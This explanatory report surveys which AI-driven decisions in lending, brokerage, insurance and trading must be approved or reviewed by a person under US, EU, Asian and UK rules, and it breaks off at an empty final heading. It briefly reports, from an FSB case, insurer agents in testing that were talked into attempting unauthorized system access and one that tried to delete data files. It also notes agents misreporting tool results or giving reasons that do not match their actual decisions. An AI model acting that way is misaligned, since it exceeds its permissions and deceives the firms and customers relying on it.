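# Human approval requirements for AI decisions in finance and healthcare

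## What a human checkpoint is and where the rules come from

A human checkpoint is a point in a process where a person must make or approve a decision, or be able to reverse it, before or after an AI system acts. The law requires some checkpoints in finance and healthcare. For example, legislatures and regulators have barred software from denying a request to pay for surgery on its own, and have given refused borrowers the right to have a person look at their case again. Firms add other checkpoints as a precaution. The two kinds can look identical from the outside, so anyone who builds or audits a checkpoint has to find out which kind it is and whether the person reviewing the decision affects the outcome.

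The question has become more pressing as firms move from AI that gives advice to AI that takes actions. In a 2026 Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, reported by Retail Banker International, more than 80% of financial firms used AI to some extent and 52% were experimenting with AI agents.

### What an agent does that a scoring model does not

Lenders have used predictive models for years. *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025), a market scan by Quick, Colter and colleagues for the research center FinRegLab, explains that such a model has one narrow job, which is to take in data about an applicant and return either a risk score or a decision to approve or deny. The same inputs give the same output until the developers update the model with newer data. When generative AI arrived, many financial firms first deployed it as a "copilot", which drafts text or suggests an answer and leaves the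 final action and the sign-off to an employee.

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using software tools, without step-by-step instructions. The tools may be databases, document readers, other models or a payment system. An agent can gather data from inside and outside the firm, decide what to do next from what it finds, write a letter and transfer money. Quick and colleagues point out that vendors also use the name for chatbots that only offer advice. The useful test for deciding where a person is needed is whether the system can change anything outside itself.

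Reviewing an AI agent is harder than reviewing a score, which is a single output. An agent produces a long trail of intermediate steps faster than anyone can read it, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Some of the errors in that trail are new. An agent may call a real tool with the wrong parameters or misreport what the tool returned, and later steps then build on the mistake. Testing each component separately does not show how the whole system will behave. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes a large life insurer whose agents, during testing, could be talked into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One of them tried to delete data files, as DIGIT reported in *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

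### Two running cases

Two invented cases will serve throughout. The first is a lender's agent for consumer loans. Someone applies online for $8,000 to replace a car, and the agent:

1. collects the documents (bank statements, payslips, a credit report);
2. verifies income by comparing the payslips with deposits into the account;
3. scores the application, calling a conventional credit model as one of its tools;
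4. decides whether to lend, and on what terms;
5. notifies the applicant;
6. pays out the money, if the answer is yes.

The second works for a health insurer. Insurers carry out utilization review, which is an assessment of whether care is medically necessary. When the insurer does this before treatment, in order to decide whether it will pay, the process is called prior authorization. A surgeon's office asks the insurer to cover a spinal operation, and the agent:

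1. reads the request;
2. retrieves the patient's records;
3. matches the records against the insurer's written criteria for that operation;
4. recommends approval or denial;
5. decides;
6. notifies the patient and the surgeon.

Either process can end in an adverse decision, meaning one that goes against the person affected, such as a refused loan or coverage that the insurer denies, delays or reduces. An early mistake in either process can also lead to a result that looks fine. Suppose the loan agent takes a fortnightly payslip for a monthly one at step 2. The credit model then correctly scores an income that is about half the true figure, and the applicant gets a low but believable score. A loan officer who sees only the score has no reason to object to it, but might catch the mistake if the payslip were shown next to the income figure.

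### Four arrangements under one name

Regulators and firms use four quite different arrangements to put a person into processes like these.

- A reserved decision is one that the law allows only a person, often a licensed professional, to make. *Example:* the coverage agent may assemble the file, but only a physician may deny the operation as medically unnecessary.
- Under prior approval, nothing takes effect until a person agrees. *Example:* the loan agent prepares the payment and a loan officer releases it.
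- Under monitoring with power to stop, the system acts by default while a person watches and can step in. *Example:* a supervisor follows the day's loan decisions on a dashboard and suspends the agent when refusals suddenly jump.
- Under review on request, a person re-examines a decision that the system has already made, if the person affected asks. *Example:* the refused applicant appeals, and a loan officer reopens the file.

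One way to tell these four checkpoints apart is to ask what happens if the human does nothing. Under prior approval, the lender doesn't pay out the loan. Under monitoring, the loan is paid out anyway, and under review on request, a refusal stands. With a reserved decision, there is no denial until the physician makes one. This works much like prior approval, except that the law also specifies who must decide. A lender can usually choose which of its staff release payments, but an insurer cannot have a claims clerk sign the denial where a statute names a physician.

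People call all four "human in the loop", partly for historical reasons. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to three separate fields. In aviation it meant an operator who prevented accidents, in the debate over autonomous weapons it meant someone who authorized the use of force, and in machine learning it meant a person whose corrections served as training data. A single approver at a bank can prevent errors, authorize actions and supply training data.

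More careful writers have tried to separate the phrase's meanings, though they divide them differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a common threefold scheme in which a person is in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (monitoring and handling exceptions) or over the loop (setting objectives and reviewing results in aggregate). The June 2026 consultation draft of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists six forms. It reserves "human-in-the-loop" for human approval of every decision, with a health insurance claim as its example, and lists separately the "kill switch" that halts a system and "contestability", such as a customer's appeal against a loan denial. A contract or policy that promises "a human in the loop" without defining it could mean almost any of these.

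*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls human approval of each action "impossible by construction" once an agent plans and acts across a long task. That seems right for actions, since the loan agent may open dozens of files and make as many tool calls for a single applicant. But the agent makes only one lending decision per application, and a person can approve that if the lender will pay for the time. The FSB draft suggests requiring human approval for only some of an agent's actions, such as high-risk actions or steps outside its original scope. Firms would define which actions need approval and which the agent may never take.

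### Why the difference matters in law

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that requiring human approval is different in kind from allowing a human veto. They call approval a "gate", because the process produces nothing without it, and a veto a "switch" on a process that runs without anyone. A well-known scale of automation from 2000 puts the two only one small step apart. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead.

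European law contains both ideas. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", which many readers take to require a gate. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, which Baum and Laux read as requiring a switch and someone prepared and positioned to use it. Meeting one requirement does not satisfy the other. For example, a clerk who clicks "approve" on every loan provides a gate but no meaningful oversight. A skilled supervisor at a dashboard may provide real oversight, but each refusal the agent sends out unaided is still a solely automated decision.

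Baum and Laux suggest that a good switch may protect people better than the gate Article 22 appears to demand. This is plausible for faults that affect many decisions at once, like a sudden run of refusals. It is much less plausible for the one applicant with the misread payslip, whom a dashboard is unlikely to pick out. They also rely on the literal wording of Article 22, but European data protection authorities do not count a token signature as human involvement.

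If certain rights exist only where a decision is solely automated, a firm benefits from saying that a human took part. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that such exemptions encourage firms to claim a "human in the loop" and leave vague what that person does. Putting a person at the last step also does not always take a decision outside the rules. In the *SCHUFA* case, which concerned a German credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, at least where the lender draws strongly on it. On that reasoning, step 3 of the loan agent's work could count as the automated decision, even with an employee's name on step 4.

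### Why regulators want a person at all

Regulators give three main reasons: accuracy, accountability, and the right of the person affected to be heard.

The most obvious reason to require human approval is accuracy. A reviewer may catch the system's errors, so the FSB draft recommends human approval of every decision where accuracy matters more than speed. Whether reviewers catch many errors is an empirical question, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against the evidence, is a reason not to assume they do.

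Accountability is a separate reason for a checkpoint, and it would apply even if the agent never erred. No regulator can fine an agent or take away its license. The FSB draft accepts that machines may do most of the active monitoring in some cases, but says that firms and individuals keep "ultimate accountability." On its own, this is a fairly weak argument for a checkpoint, since the lender is answerable for its loans whether or not an employee looked at each one. The argument is stronger when the law requires a particular professional to answer for a particular judgment, as with the physician and the spinal operation.

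The right to be heard belongs to the applicant or patient. Where Article 22 allows an automated decision because it is necessary for a contract or the person consented, that person can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the result. This can also help catch errors, since an applicant knows how often they are paid and may be the only person in the process who can see at once that the income figure is wrong.

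These reasons do not all favor the same arrangement. Requiring human approval before a decision might improve accuracy but still give the applicant no chance to speak. An appeal gives the applicant that chance, but only after the refusal, and it doesn't help people who never appeal. A firm that satisfies one rule about human involvement may therefore not satisfy another.

### Law, guidance and voluntary standards

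The rules also differ in legal force. Statutes and regulations have the most, because they are binding. A firm that breaches Article 22 of the GDPR risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Below them is supervisory guidance, a regulator's statement of what it expects. Guidance is not law, but it shapes examinations and enforcement, so a bank that ignores it can expect uncomfortable questions and perhaps a worse risk rating. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on AI risk management on October 7, 2026. When MAS proposed them, the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners accurately described them as "supervisory expectations" in *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025). The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert now lists the same guidelines as "requirements" that "enter into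 force" in October 2027 and October 2028. The dates are correct, but a compliance officer who saw only that entry would reasonably think Singapore had passed a law. Many of the "requirements" for human approval that vendors and consultants quote are guidance of this sort.

Voluntary standards have the least force. The FSB's final sound practices, published on October 15, 2026, ask firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, as The Express Tribune reported in *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). All 12 practices are voluntary, so firms are not required to set these triggers, but if a firm does, its own policy requires the agent to seek approval. The final text drops the draft's advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals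 in unexpected ways.

Voluntary guidance tends to become more binding over time, though. The law firm Skadden, in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expected even the June draft to influence supervisors in many countries. The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, evidently expected this too, since it asked in its July response that nobody turn the practices and their case studies into prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). A lender that bases its payout approval on the FSB's advice therefore does so voluntarily today, but its examiners may well come to expect it.

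## Which decisions US financial regulators reserve for people

US financial law lets firms use software to make most individual decisions. No federal rule requires a loan officer to approve or refuse an $8,000 car loan, and a stock order can reach an exchange without a person reviewing it. The clearest exceptions are in brokerage, where a qualified supervisor must approve most advertising before customers see it. For most other decisions, regulators require a result, such as an accurate reason for refusing a loan, and let the firm choose how much of the work a person does.

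### Refusing a consumer loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (the federal law against discrimination in lending) and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give rejected applicants the specific, principal reasons for the refusal or explain how to get them. Lenders can't just tell applicants that they missed the qualifying score or fell short of the lender's internal standards. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

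Regulation B doesn't require a person to make credit decisions. It defines a "credit scoring system" as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically" and may determine on its own who is creditworthy. The regulation does restrict such systems, for instance in how they can use an applicant's age.

The duty to give reasons is still a serious constraint on an agent. Developers can usually trace a low score from a conventional credit model to particular inputs. But an agent built on a language model can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with what drove its decision. A lender that mails this explanation may break the rule even if an employee signed the letter. Taking the reasons from the score and the recorded lending criteria is safer than having the loan agent compose them afterwards.

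Suppose the agent refuses the loan because it misread the payslip. The letter might cite "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", a reason from Regulation B's sample form. The lender did consider that factor, and the applicant may well guess that the lender has the wrong income. Regulation B doesn't give the applicant a right to have a person reopen the file, though some state laws on automated decisions may.

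Federal rules that require a person to make a decision about a loan do so explicitly. Under Regulation O, a bank's board must approve in advance certain large loans to the bank's own directors and executives. For many larger mortgages, a licensed or certified appraiser must value the property. These examples make it hard to argue that Regulation B implicitly requires a person to decide on an ordinary car loan.

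### What bank examiners look for

If the lender is a bank, its examiners will also review how it controls its models. For fifteen years they worked from SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on "model risk", the risk of losses and bad decisions from faulty or misused models. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, and the OCC announced it in Bulletin 2026-13.

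The new guidance is weaker than most supervisory guidance. The agencies wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act when poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or unsafe or unsound practices. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Even for the models it covers, the guidance doesn't call for a person to approve individual decisions. The human judgment it describes is "effective challenge", in which objective experts criticize the model itself and have enough independence and standing to get it changed. They might ask whether a credit model suits borrowers with irregular pay, but they would have no reason to review one applicant's car loan.

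The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers the conventional credit model that the loan agent calls at step 3, but not the agent itself, which reads the payslips and makes the decision. The mistake in the payslip example falls outside the guidance because the agent made it, while the credit model worked correctly.

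A bank would be unwise to treat this exclusion as permission to run the agent without controls. In a footnote, the agencies wrote that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance. Regulation B and all other laws still apply. The bank must therefore decide where the loan agent needs approval, and it should record its reasons. More guidance may follow, since OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". The agencies do not appear to have issued one as of early December 2026.

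On November 4, 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a more specific framework, Bulletin 2026-54, for examining banks' use of "super intelligence", a recent executive order's term for what the government previously called artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions and payments, among other uses, and mainly addresses the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), "human-in-the-loop" in the framework generally means that a person must give approval beforehand, and "human-on-the-loop" means that a person monitors the system and can stop it. The choice between them may depend on how serious and reversible the consequences are, how autonomous the system is and how many cases it handles.

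By these criteria, paying out the $8,000 deserves more control than drafting the letter. The OCC (2026) similarly says that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. But the OCC said it was not imposing this on banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the agency doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the document.

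*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine examination, with detailed questions about governance, vendors and kill switches. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received their own set of questions and risk tiers from their umbrella group in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). No regulatory text prescribes a particular answer, but a bank that cannot explain how it would stop its loan agent will have a difficult examination.

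### Reporting suspicious activity

Banks must also watch for money laundering and other crimes and file suspicious activity reports with the Treasury. Bank Secrecy Act regulations generally require a bank to file one when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a transaction of at least $5,000 involves criminal proceeds, evades the reporting rules or has no apparent lawful purpose. The regulations place this duty on the bank and do not say that a person must make each decision to file.

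The rules require the bank to designate someone to coordinate and monitor day-to-day compliance. The federal examination manual describes investigators as typically sending their findings to a final decision maker, either an individual or a committee, and treats the decision to file a suspicious activity report as a subjective judgment. The manual is guidance and describes this process only as typical, but a bank that let an AI agent make the final decision would depart from what examiners are used to seeing.

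The risk is greater when an agent decides not to file. An unnecessary report wastes investigators' time and may harm an innocent customer, but a missed one can put the bank in breach. A bank can have "reason to suspect" even if nobody suspected anything. If its systems held the evidence and an agent closed the alert, the bank can hardly defend itself by saying that no employee saw it. So it makes sense to have a person decide whether to file, and to have people check at least a sample of the alerts that the agent closes earlier in the process. The law doesn't explicitly require either control.

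### Where brokers need a principal's approval

Brokerage firms face much firmer requirements. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, writes rules that bind its member firms and can fine or expel a firm that breaks them. Several of these rules refer to a "registered principal", a supervisor who has qualified and registered with FINRA for that role.

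The plainest example of prior approval is FINRA Rule 2210, which requires a principal to approve each retail communication before the firm first uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. A retail communication is a written message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. An AI agent can draft a newsletter about a new fund, but cannot send it to a thousand customers until a principal approves. Some retail communications are exempt from prior approval, including posts in interactive online forums.

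A message to 25 or fewer retail investors counts as correspondence, which a principal does not have to approve in advance. If an agent sends a slightly different email to each of a thousand customers but the sales pitch is the same, a firm would be rash to treat the emails as correspondence. It is safer to have a principal approve the common text and to stop the agent from changing anything important in it.

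FINRA Rule 3110, the general supervision rule, requires a firm's procedures to provide for a principal to review its securities transactions and record that review in writing. The firm may use a risk-based system to select the transactions that need detailed review, so a principal doesn't have to study every trade. For correspondence, the record must identify the reviewer, the message and the date, and merely opening a message doesn't count as reviewing it. Software can choose and rank the cases, but the principal remains responsible for the review.

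In June 2021, FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in restitution for failures that included letting software do a principal's job. FINRA Rule 2360 requires a qualified principal to approve or reject a customer's account for options trading. Robinhood's written procedures assigned this task to principals, but in practice the firm relied on what it called "option account approval bots", with little human oversight. FINRA found that the bots often used inconsistent or illogical information and approved thousands of customers who failed the firm's criteria or whose accounts showed warning signs.

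### What FINRA has said about agents

FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, lists "AI agents acting autonomously without human validation and approval" as a risk, according to FINRA's announcement. The report is often cited as requiring human approval of AI agents, but it creates no new rules, as GRC Report's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk* notes, and its suggestions on agents are things that firms "may want to consider".

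The report is still useful evidence of how FINRA will apply the binding rules. DLA Piper (2025) reads it to mean that FINRA expects a firm to have at least some human oversight "and/or" modified quality control testing to show that its written procedures for generative AI are reasonably designed. On that reading, good testing might sometimes replace a human reviewer. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) highlights more concrete measures, including logs of prompts and outputs, records of which model version the firm used and when, and human review with regular checks for errors or bias.

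FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* explains that agents strain ordinary supervision because they lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the transparency and predictability that supervisors usually count on. FINRA's rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, as Covington's *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI* (2025) stresses. An agent that emails an unapproved advertisement to a thousand customers therefore breaks Rule 2210, while one that reconciles two internal spreadsheets without approval probably breaks no rule. FINRA's 2027 report covers agents again, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026).

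### Sending orders to the market

In trading, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took nearly the opposite approach. Its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that connect to an exchange or let their customers connect. The broker must have controls that stop orders above preset credit or capital limits, reject orders that look wrong in price or size, and catch duplicates. These controls have to work before the order reaches the market, which in practice means software, because a person approving each order would be far too slow.

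In 2012, a faulty system at Knight Capital, a large trading firm, sent more than four million orders into the market in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the problem, but nobody acted on them. The SEC later fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. A hard limit that blocked the orders would have been more reliable than better monitoring, though monitoring might also have helped.

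People still have duties under the rule, though they don't have to approve individual orders. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of executed trades, the firm must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. FINRA also requires the people primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing a trading algorithm to qualify and register as securities traders.

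### Property and life insurance

States regulate insurance in the US, so no single national rule covers a denied roof claim or a refused life policy. The closest thing to a common text on AI is the model bulletin that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' association, adopted in December 2023. It applies only in states that issue it, and about half had done so by 2025. Regulators use it to explain how existing insurance law applies to AI, without adding new law, and to tell insurers to keep a written program for controlling their use of AI, which examiners can ask to see.

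The bulletin doesn't reserve any decisions for people. It lists the extent of human involvement in the final decision as one factor that should determine how strong an insurer's controls are. An insurer that lets an AI agent deny roof claims on its own should therefore expect to need better testing and monitoring than one whose adjusters make those decisions.

The binding rules mostly concern how insurers handle claims. State laws based on the NAIC's models bar insurers from refusing claims without a reasonable investigation, and commonly require a denial to cite the policy provision it is based on. Some states also require life insurers that refuse an application to give their reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. An AI agent could in principle meet all these requirements, much as it could meet those of Regulation B.

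Many states license the people who settle claims, and some expressly allow automated systems to resolve claims for insured phones and similar devices under a licensed adjuster's responsibility. That permission is only weak evidence that other claims need a licensed person, because many states exempt insurers' own employees from licensing. An insurer should still check the law in each state before it automates denials.

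Laws that directly bar AI from denying claims on its own have mainly dealt with health coverage. Florida legislators have tried to go further with bills for the 2025 and 2026 sessions that would require a qualified human professional to decide on claim denials. Insurers there need to check the current statute.

Examinations of insurers' AI are becoming more detailed. Twelve states have been testing an NAIC supplement for these evaluations since March 2026. The commissioner leading the update said they had met almost weekly, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). Some states used the supplement in planned examinations, and others sent it out as a separate questionnaire. Examiners want to know what each system is for, what data it uses, how the insurer validated it and whether the insurer can explain its results, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*.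 Regulators planned to consider a final version of the supplement at the NAIC's fall meeting.

| Decision | Text | Force | Must a person decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a consumer loan | Regulation B | Binding | No, but the lender must give specific and accurate reasons |
| Rely on a conventional credit model at a bank | SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | Guidance without enforceable standards | No; experts should challenge the model |
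| Let an agent act at a bank | OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | Resource for examiners; sets no expectations for banks | No; examiners may ask about human control |
| File a suspicious activity report | Bank Secrecy Act regulations; federal examination manual | Binding duty to report; the manual is guidance | Not expressly, but the manual describes a human decision maker |
| Send a retail communication | FINRA Rule 2210 | Binding | Yes, a principal must approve first, with some exceptions |
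| Review a broker's transactions and correspondence | FINRA Rule 3110 | Binding | Yes, though the firm can select cases by risk |
| Approve an account for options trading | FINRA Rule 2360 | Binding | Yes, a qualified principal |
| Let an agent do other work at a broker | FINRA's 2026 oversight report | Guidance | No general requirement; existing rules still apply |
| Send an order to an exchange | SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Binding | No; automated controls must screen it |
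| Deny a property or life insurance claim | State claims laws; NAIC model bulletin | Claims laws bind; the bulletin is guidance | Generally no, but check state claims and licensing law |

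## Which decisions financial regulators in Europe and Asia reserve for people

Financial regulators in Europe and Asia also leave most individual decisions to firms. Hong Kong's securities regulator comes closest to requiring prior approval specifically for AI, since it expects a person to check investment advice written by a language model. European Union law gives borrowers the right to have a person review an automated credit assessment, and China requires banks to back up automatic loan approvals with manual review. Singapore and the United Kingdom have set broader expectations and leave firms to work out where a person is needed.

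### Investment advice in Hong Kong

The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) licenses Hong Kong's brokers, fund managers and investment advisers. On November 12, 2024, it sent them a circular on generative AI language models that classes investment recommendations, advice and research as high-risk uses. According to the financial services firm IQ-EQ, these uses are high-risk because inaccurate output may misinform investors or lead a firm to recommend unsuitable products.

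For these uses, the SFC expects "a human in the loop to review output before relaying it to the user", as summarised by Clifford Chance (2024). The law firm Linklaters connects this review to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent but false statements, so the reviewer's main job is to check facts. If a broker's chatbot drafts a reply to a client that gives the wrong annual fee for a bond fund, an adviser who sees only the draft will probably miss the error, but one who also has the fund's fact sheet can correct it.

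Freshfields instead describes the requirement as human review of all output "before any outcome is actioned". The two descriptions have the same effect for a chatbot that only answers questions. But if an agent picks a fund and buys it without first messaging the client, Clifford Chance's wording might not cover the purchase, while Freshfields' clearly would. A firm building such an agent should put the approval before the message or the purchase, whichever comes first.

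The SFC also concedes that a blanket requirement can be impractical, and Clifford Chance notes that there may be flexibility depending on the use. This matters a lot for chatbots, because clients expect replies within seconds and an adviser can't read thousands of them a day at that speed. It helps firms that publish written research much less, because an analyst can read a report before it goes out.

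For high-risk uses, a firm that does without the review must still validate the model and keep monitoring it, test whether rewording a question changes the answer, and tell users that they are dealing with AI. It would also be wise to ask the SFC first. According to A&O Shearman, adopting a high-risk use may require a firm to notify the regulator, and the SFC encourages firms to discuss their plans early.

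The circular is guidance, but the SFC can count ignoring it against a firm when judging whether the firm is fit to keep its license. The SFC does not appear to have changed the review requirement since. As of June 2026, Digital Policy Alert's timeline listed nothing after the circular's adoption. The law firm Debevoise suspected in *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong's SFC* (2024) that the circular would influence other regulators. There is little sign of this so far on human review, since neither Singapore nor the UK has introduced an equivalent check on AI-written advice.

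### Hong Kong's banks

In August 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises banks, published a circular on generative AI and consumer protection. It asked banks to keep a person in control of decisions during the early stage of deploying generative AI in customer-facing services, so that the output is accurate and not misleading. Banks should also let customers opt out of generative AI or ask for a person to intervene, as far as practicable. A bank that can't offer an opt-out should give customers a way to request a review.

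The HKMA's guidance covers more kinds of decision than the SFC's circular does. A Hong Kong bank's loan agent would fall under it if the agent used generative AI to deal with applicants, even though a car loan doesn't involve investment advice. But the HKMA did not define when the "early stage" ends. A bank that starts with a loan officer approving every refusal should decide in advance, and write down, what evidence would justify stopping, such as a low error rate on several thousand checked cases. Otherwise the bank will probably stop when the backlog gets too long. Customers keep the right to ask for a review after the early stage ends.

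### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on AI risk management on October 7, 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, which makes them much broader than the US model risk guidance, which leaves out generative and agentic AI.

MAS has given firms two deadlines, which Digital Policy Alert lists as October 7, 2027 for the parts on oversight and risk management systems and October 7, 2028 for the parts on life-cycle controls and capability. A bank therefore has until the first date to settle who is responsible for AI and how to rate the risk of each use, and until the second to put the detailed controls in place around each system.

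The human oversight requirements probably apply mostly from the later date. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) lists human oversight among the life-cycle controls in the draft MAS published in November 2025, along with testing, fairness and data management. The draft did not reserve any particular decision for a person. Firms would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it, and apply controls in proportion.

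Under that approach, the loan agent would rate higher than a tool that drafts marketing copy, because it affects whether people can borrow and the lender relies on it for the decision itself. The bank would still have to choose whether staff approve the agent's decisions in advance, monitor them or review them on request, and an examiner could disagree with its choice. A handbook that MAS published in March 2026 offers some practical help. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes it as central to MAS's risk management toolkit.

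MAS plans to consult specifically on AI agents in 2027, and its more detailed expectations may arrive before the 2028 date. A firm that builds an approval step for an agent now should therefore make that step easy to move.

### Credit assessments in the European Union

The EU's second Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) gives borrowers the clearest right to human review. EU countries had to apply their national versions from November 20, 2026. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not ordinary mortgages, so it would cover the loan in the running case.

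Article 18 requires lenders to assess whether a consumer can repay. Where that assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", the consumer can request human intervention from the lender. This consists of three rights:

- to get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- to express a point of view;
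- to ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

A lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant without undue delay. If the assessment relied on automated processing, the lender must also disclose this and tell the applicant about the right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

Under Article 18, an applicant can ask for a review if the assessment "involves" automated processing, even if a loan officer made the final decision. An assessment meets this condition if the agent verified the applicant's income and called a credit model. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, a lender can try to argue that an employee's involvement takes the decision outside the rule.

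In the running case, the applicant asks for a review after the lender refuses the loan. A loan officer reopens the file and explains that the recorded income was too low, and the applicant replies that the payslip covers two weeks, not a month. The officer could easily have missed this mistake by checking only the credit model's score, which was correct for the recorded income. The lender therefore needs to keep the payslip, the extracted figure and the score together so that the reviewer can check each step.

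Article 18 provides for a review only when the applicant requests one, so the agent can still send the refusal. Applicants who assume the lender was right and give up get no review. Lenders that operate in several EU countries need to check each country's law, because a directive takes effect through national legislation and the details may differ. Data protection law and the EU AI Act also set requirements for credit scoring.

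The EU requires people to monitor trading algorithms but does not require them to approve each order. Under a 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading, the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk control function must both monitor it in real time while it sends orders. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once. These requirements go further than the US market access rule, which relies mainly on automated limits that European firms also need.

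### Loans in China and South Korea

China's 2020 rules on commercial banks' online lending require a bank to set up manual review as a necessary supplement to automatic approval by its risk models. The bank must define the conditions that trigger this review, which the rules don't prescribe. For instance, it might send a case to a person when the stated income and the account deposits don't match, a check that could have caught the misread payslip. This requirement is more useful to a builder than a general call for oversight, because an auditor can check the list of triggers and count how often each one fired.

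South Korea's general AI law, in force since January 2026, treats loan screening as a "high-impact" use and requires people to manage and supervise such systems. It doesn't require a person to approve each loan. A lender could probably comply in several ways, such as by appointing a supervisor who monitors results and can suspend the system.

### Why the UK has no AI-specific rule

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, has declined to write rules for AI. Its chief data officer told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it did not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules", according to BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025). The FCA repeated this position in June 2026, according to *AI in asset management* by the accounting firm Buzzacott. The FCA reasons that its existing rules concern customer outcomes and apply whatever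 technology a firm uses, and that rules about a particular technology would date quickly.

Several existing rules bear on human checkpoints even so. Buzzacott's *The FCA's approach to AI* lists the main ones:

- The Consumer Duty requires firms to act in good faith towards retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm.
- The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives answerable for their areas of the business.
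- The rules on systems and controls cover risk management and outsourcing.
- The complaints rules set out how a firm must deal with a customer who objects.

None of these requires a loan officer to approve or refuse a car loan. But suppose a UK lender's agent keeps misreading fortnightly payslips, and complaints start to mention it. Further wrongful refusals are then foreseeable harm, and the executive responsible for lending will have to show what they did about it. Doing nothing because no rule mentions AI would be hard to defend. The best response would be to correct the agent, and it would be reasonable to send every fortnightly payslip to a person until that is done.

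The complaints rules come closest to providing a review on request. A firm must investigate each complaint competently, diligently and impartially, and a dissatisfied customer can usually take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Running the same agent on the same file again would probably not count as an impartial investigation. UK data protection law separately gives people a right to human intervention in some significant automated decisions.

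This approach leaves firms to guess how general rules apply to unfamiliar systems. Firms welcomed the FCA's stance but struggled to work out how the rules applied, according to *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), a Latham & Watkins analysis published by LawFuel. In January 2026, the Treasury Committee criticized the regulators' "wait-and-see" approach and asked the FCA for comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year.

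On October 19, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a page of examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision and from firms' tests in its AI Lab. The guidance focuses on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Latham & Watkins expects supervisors to look at firms' AI more closely and advises firms to compare each of their uses with the examples. The examples don't add new obligations, but supervisors are likely to question a lender whose AI agent resembles an example of poor practice.

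### Customers who send their own agents

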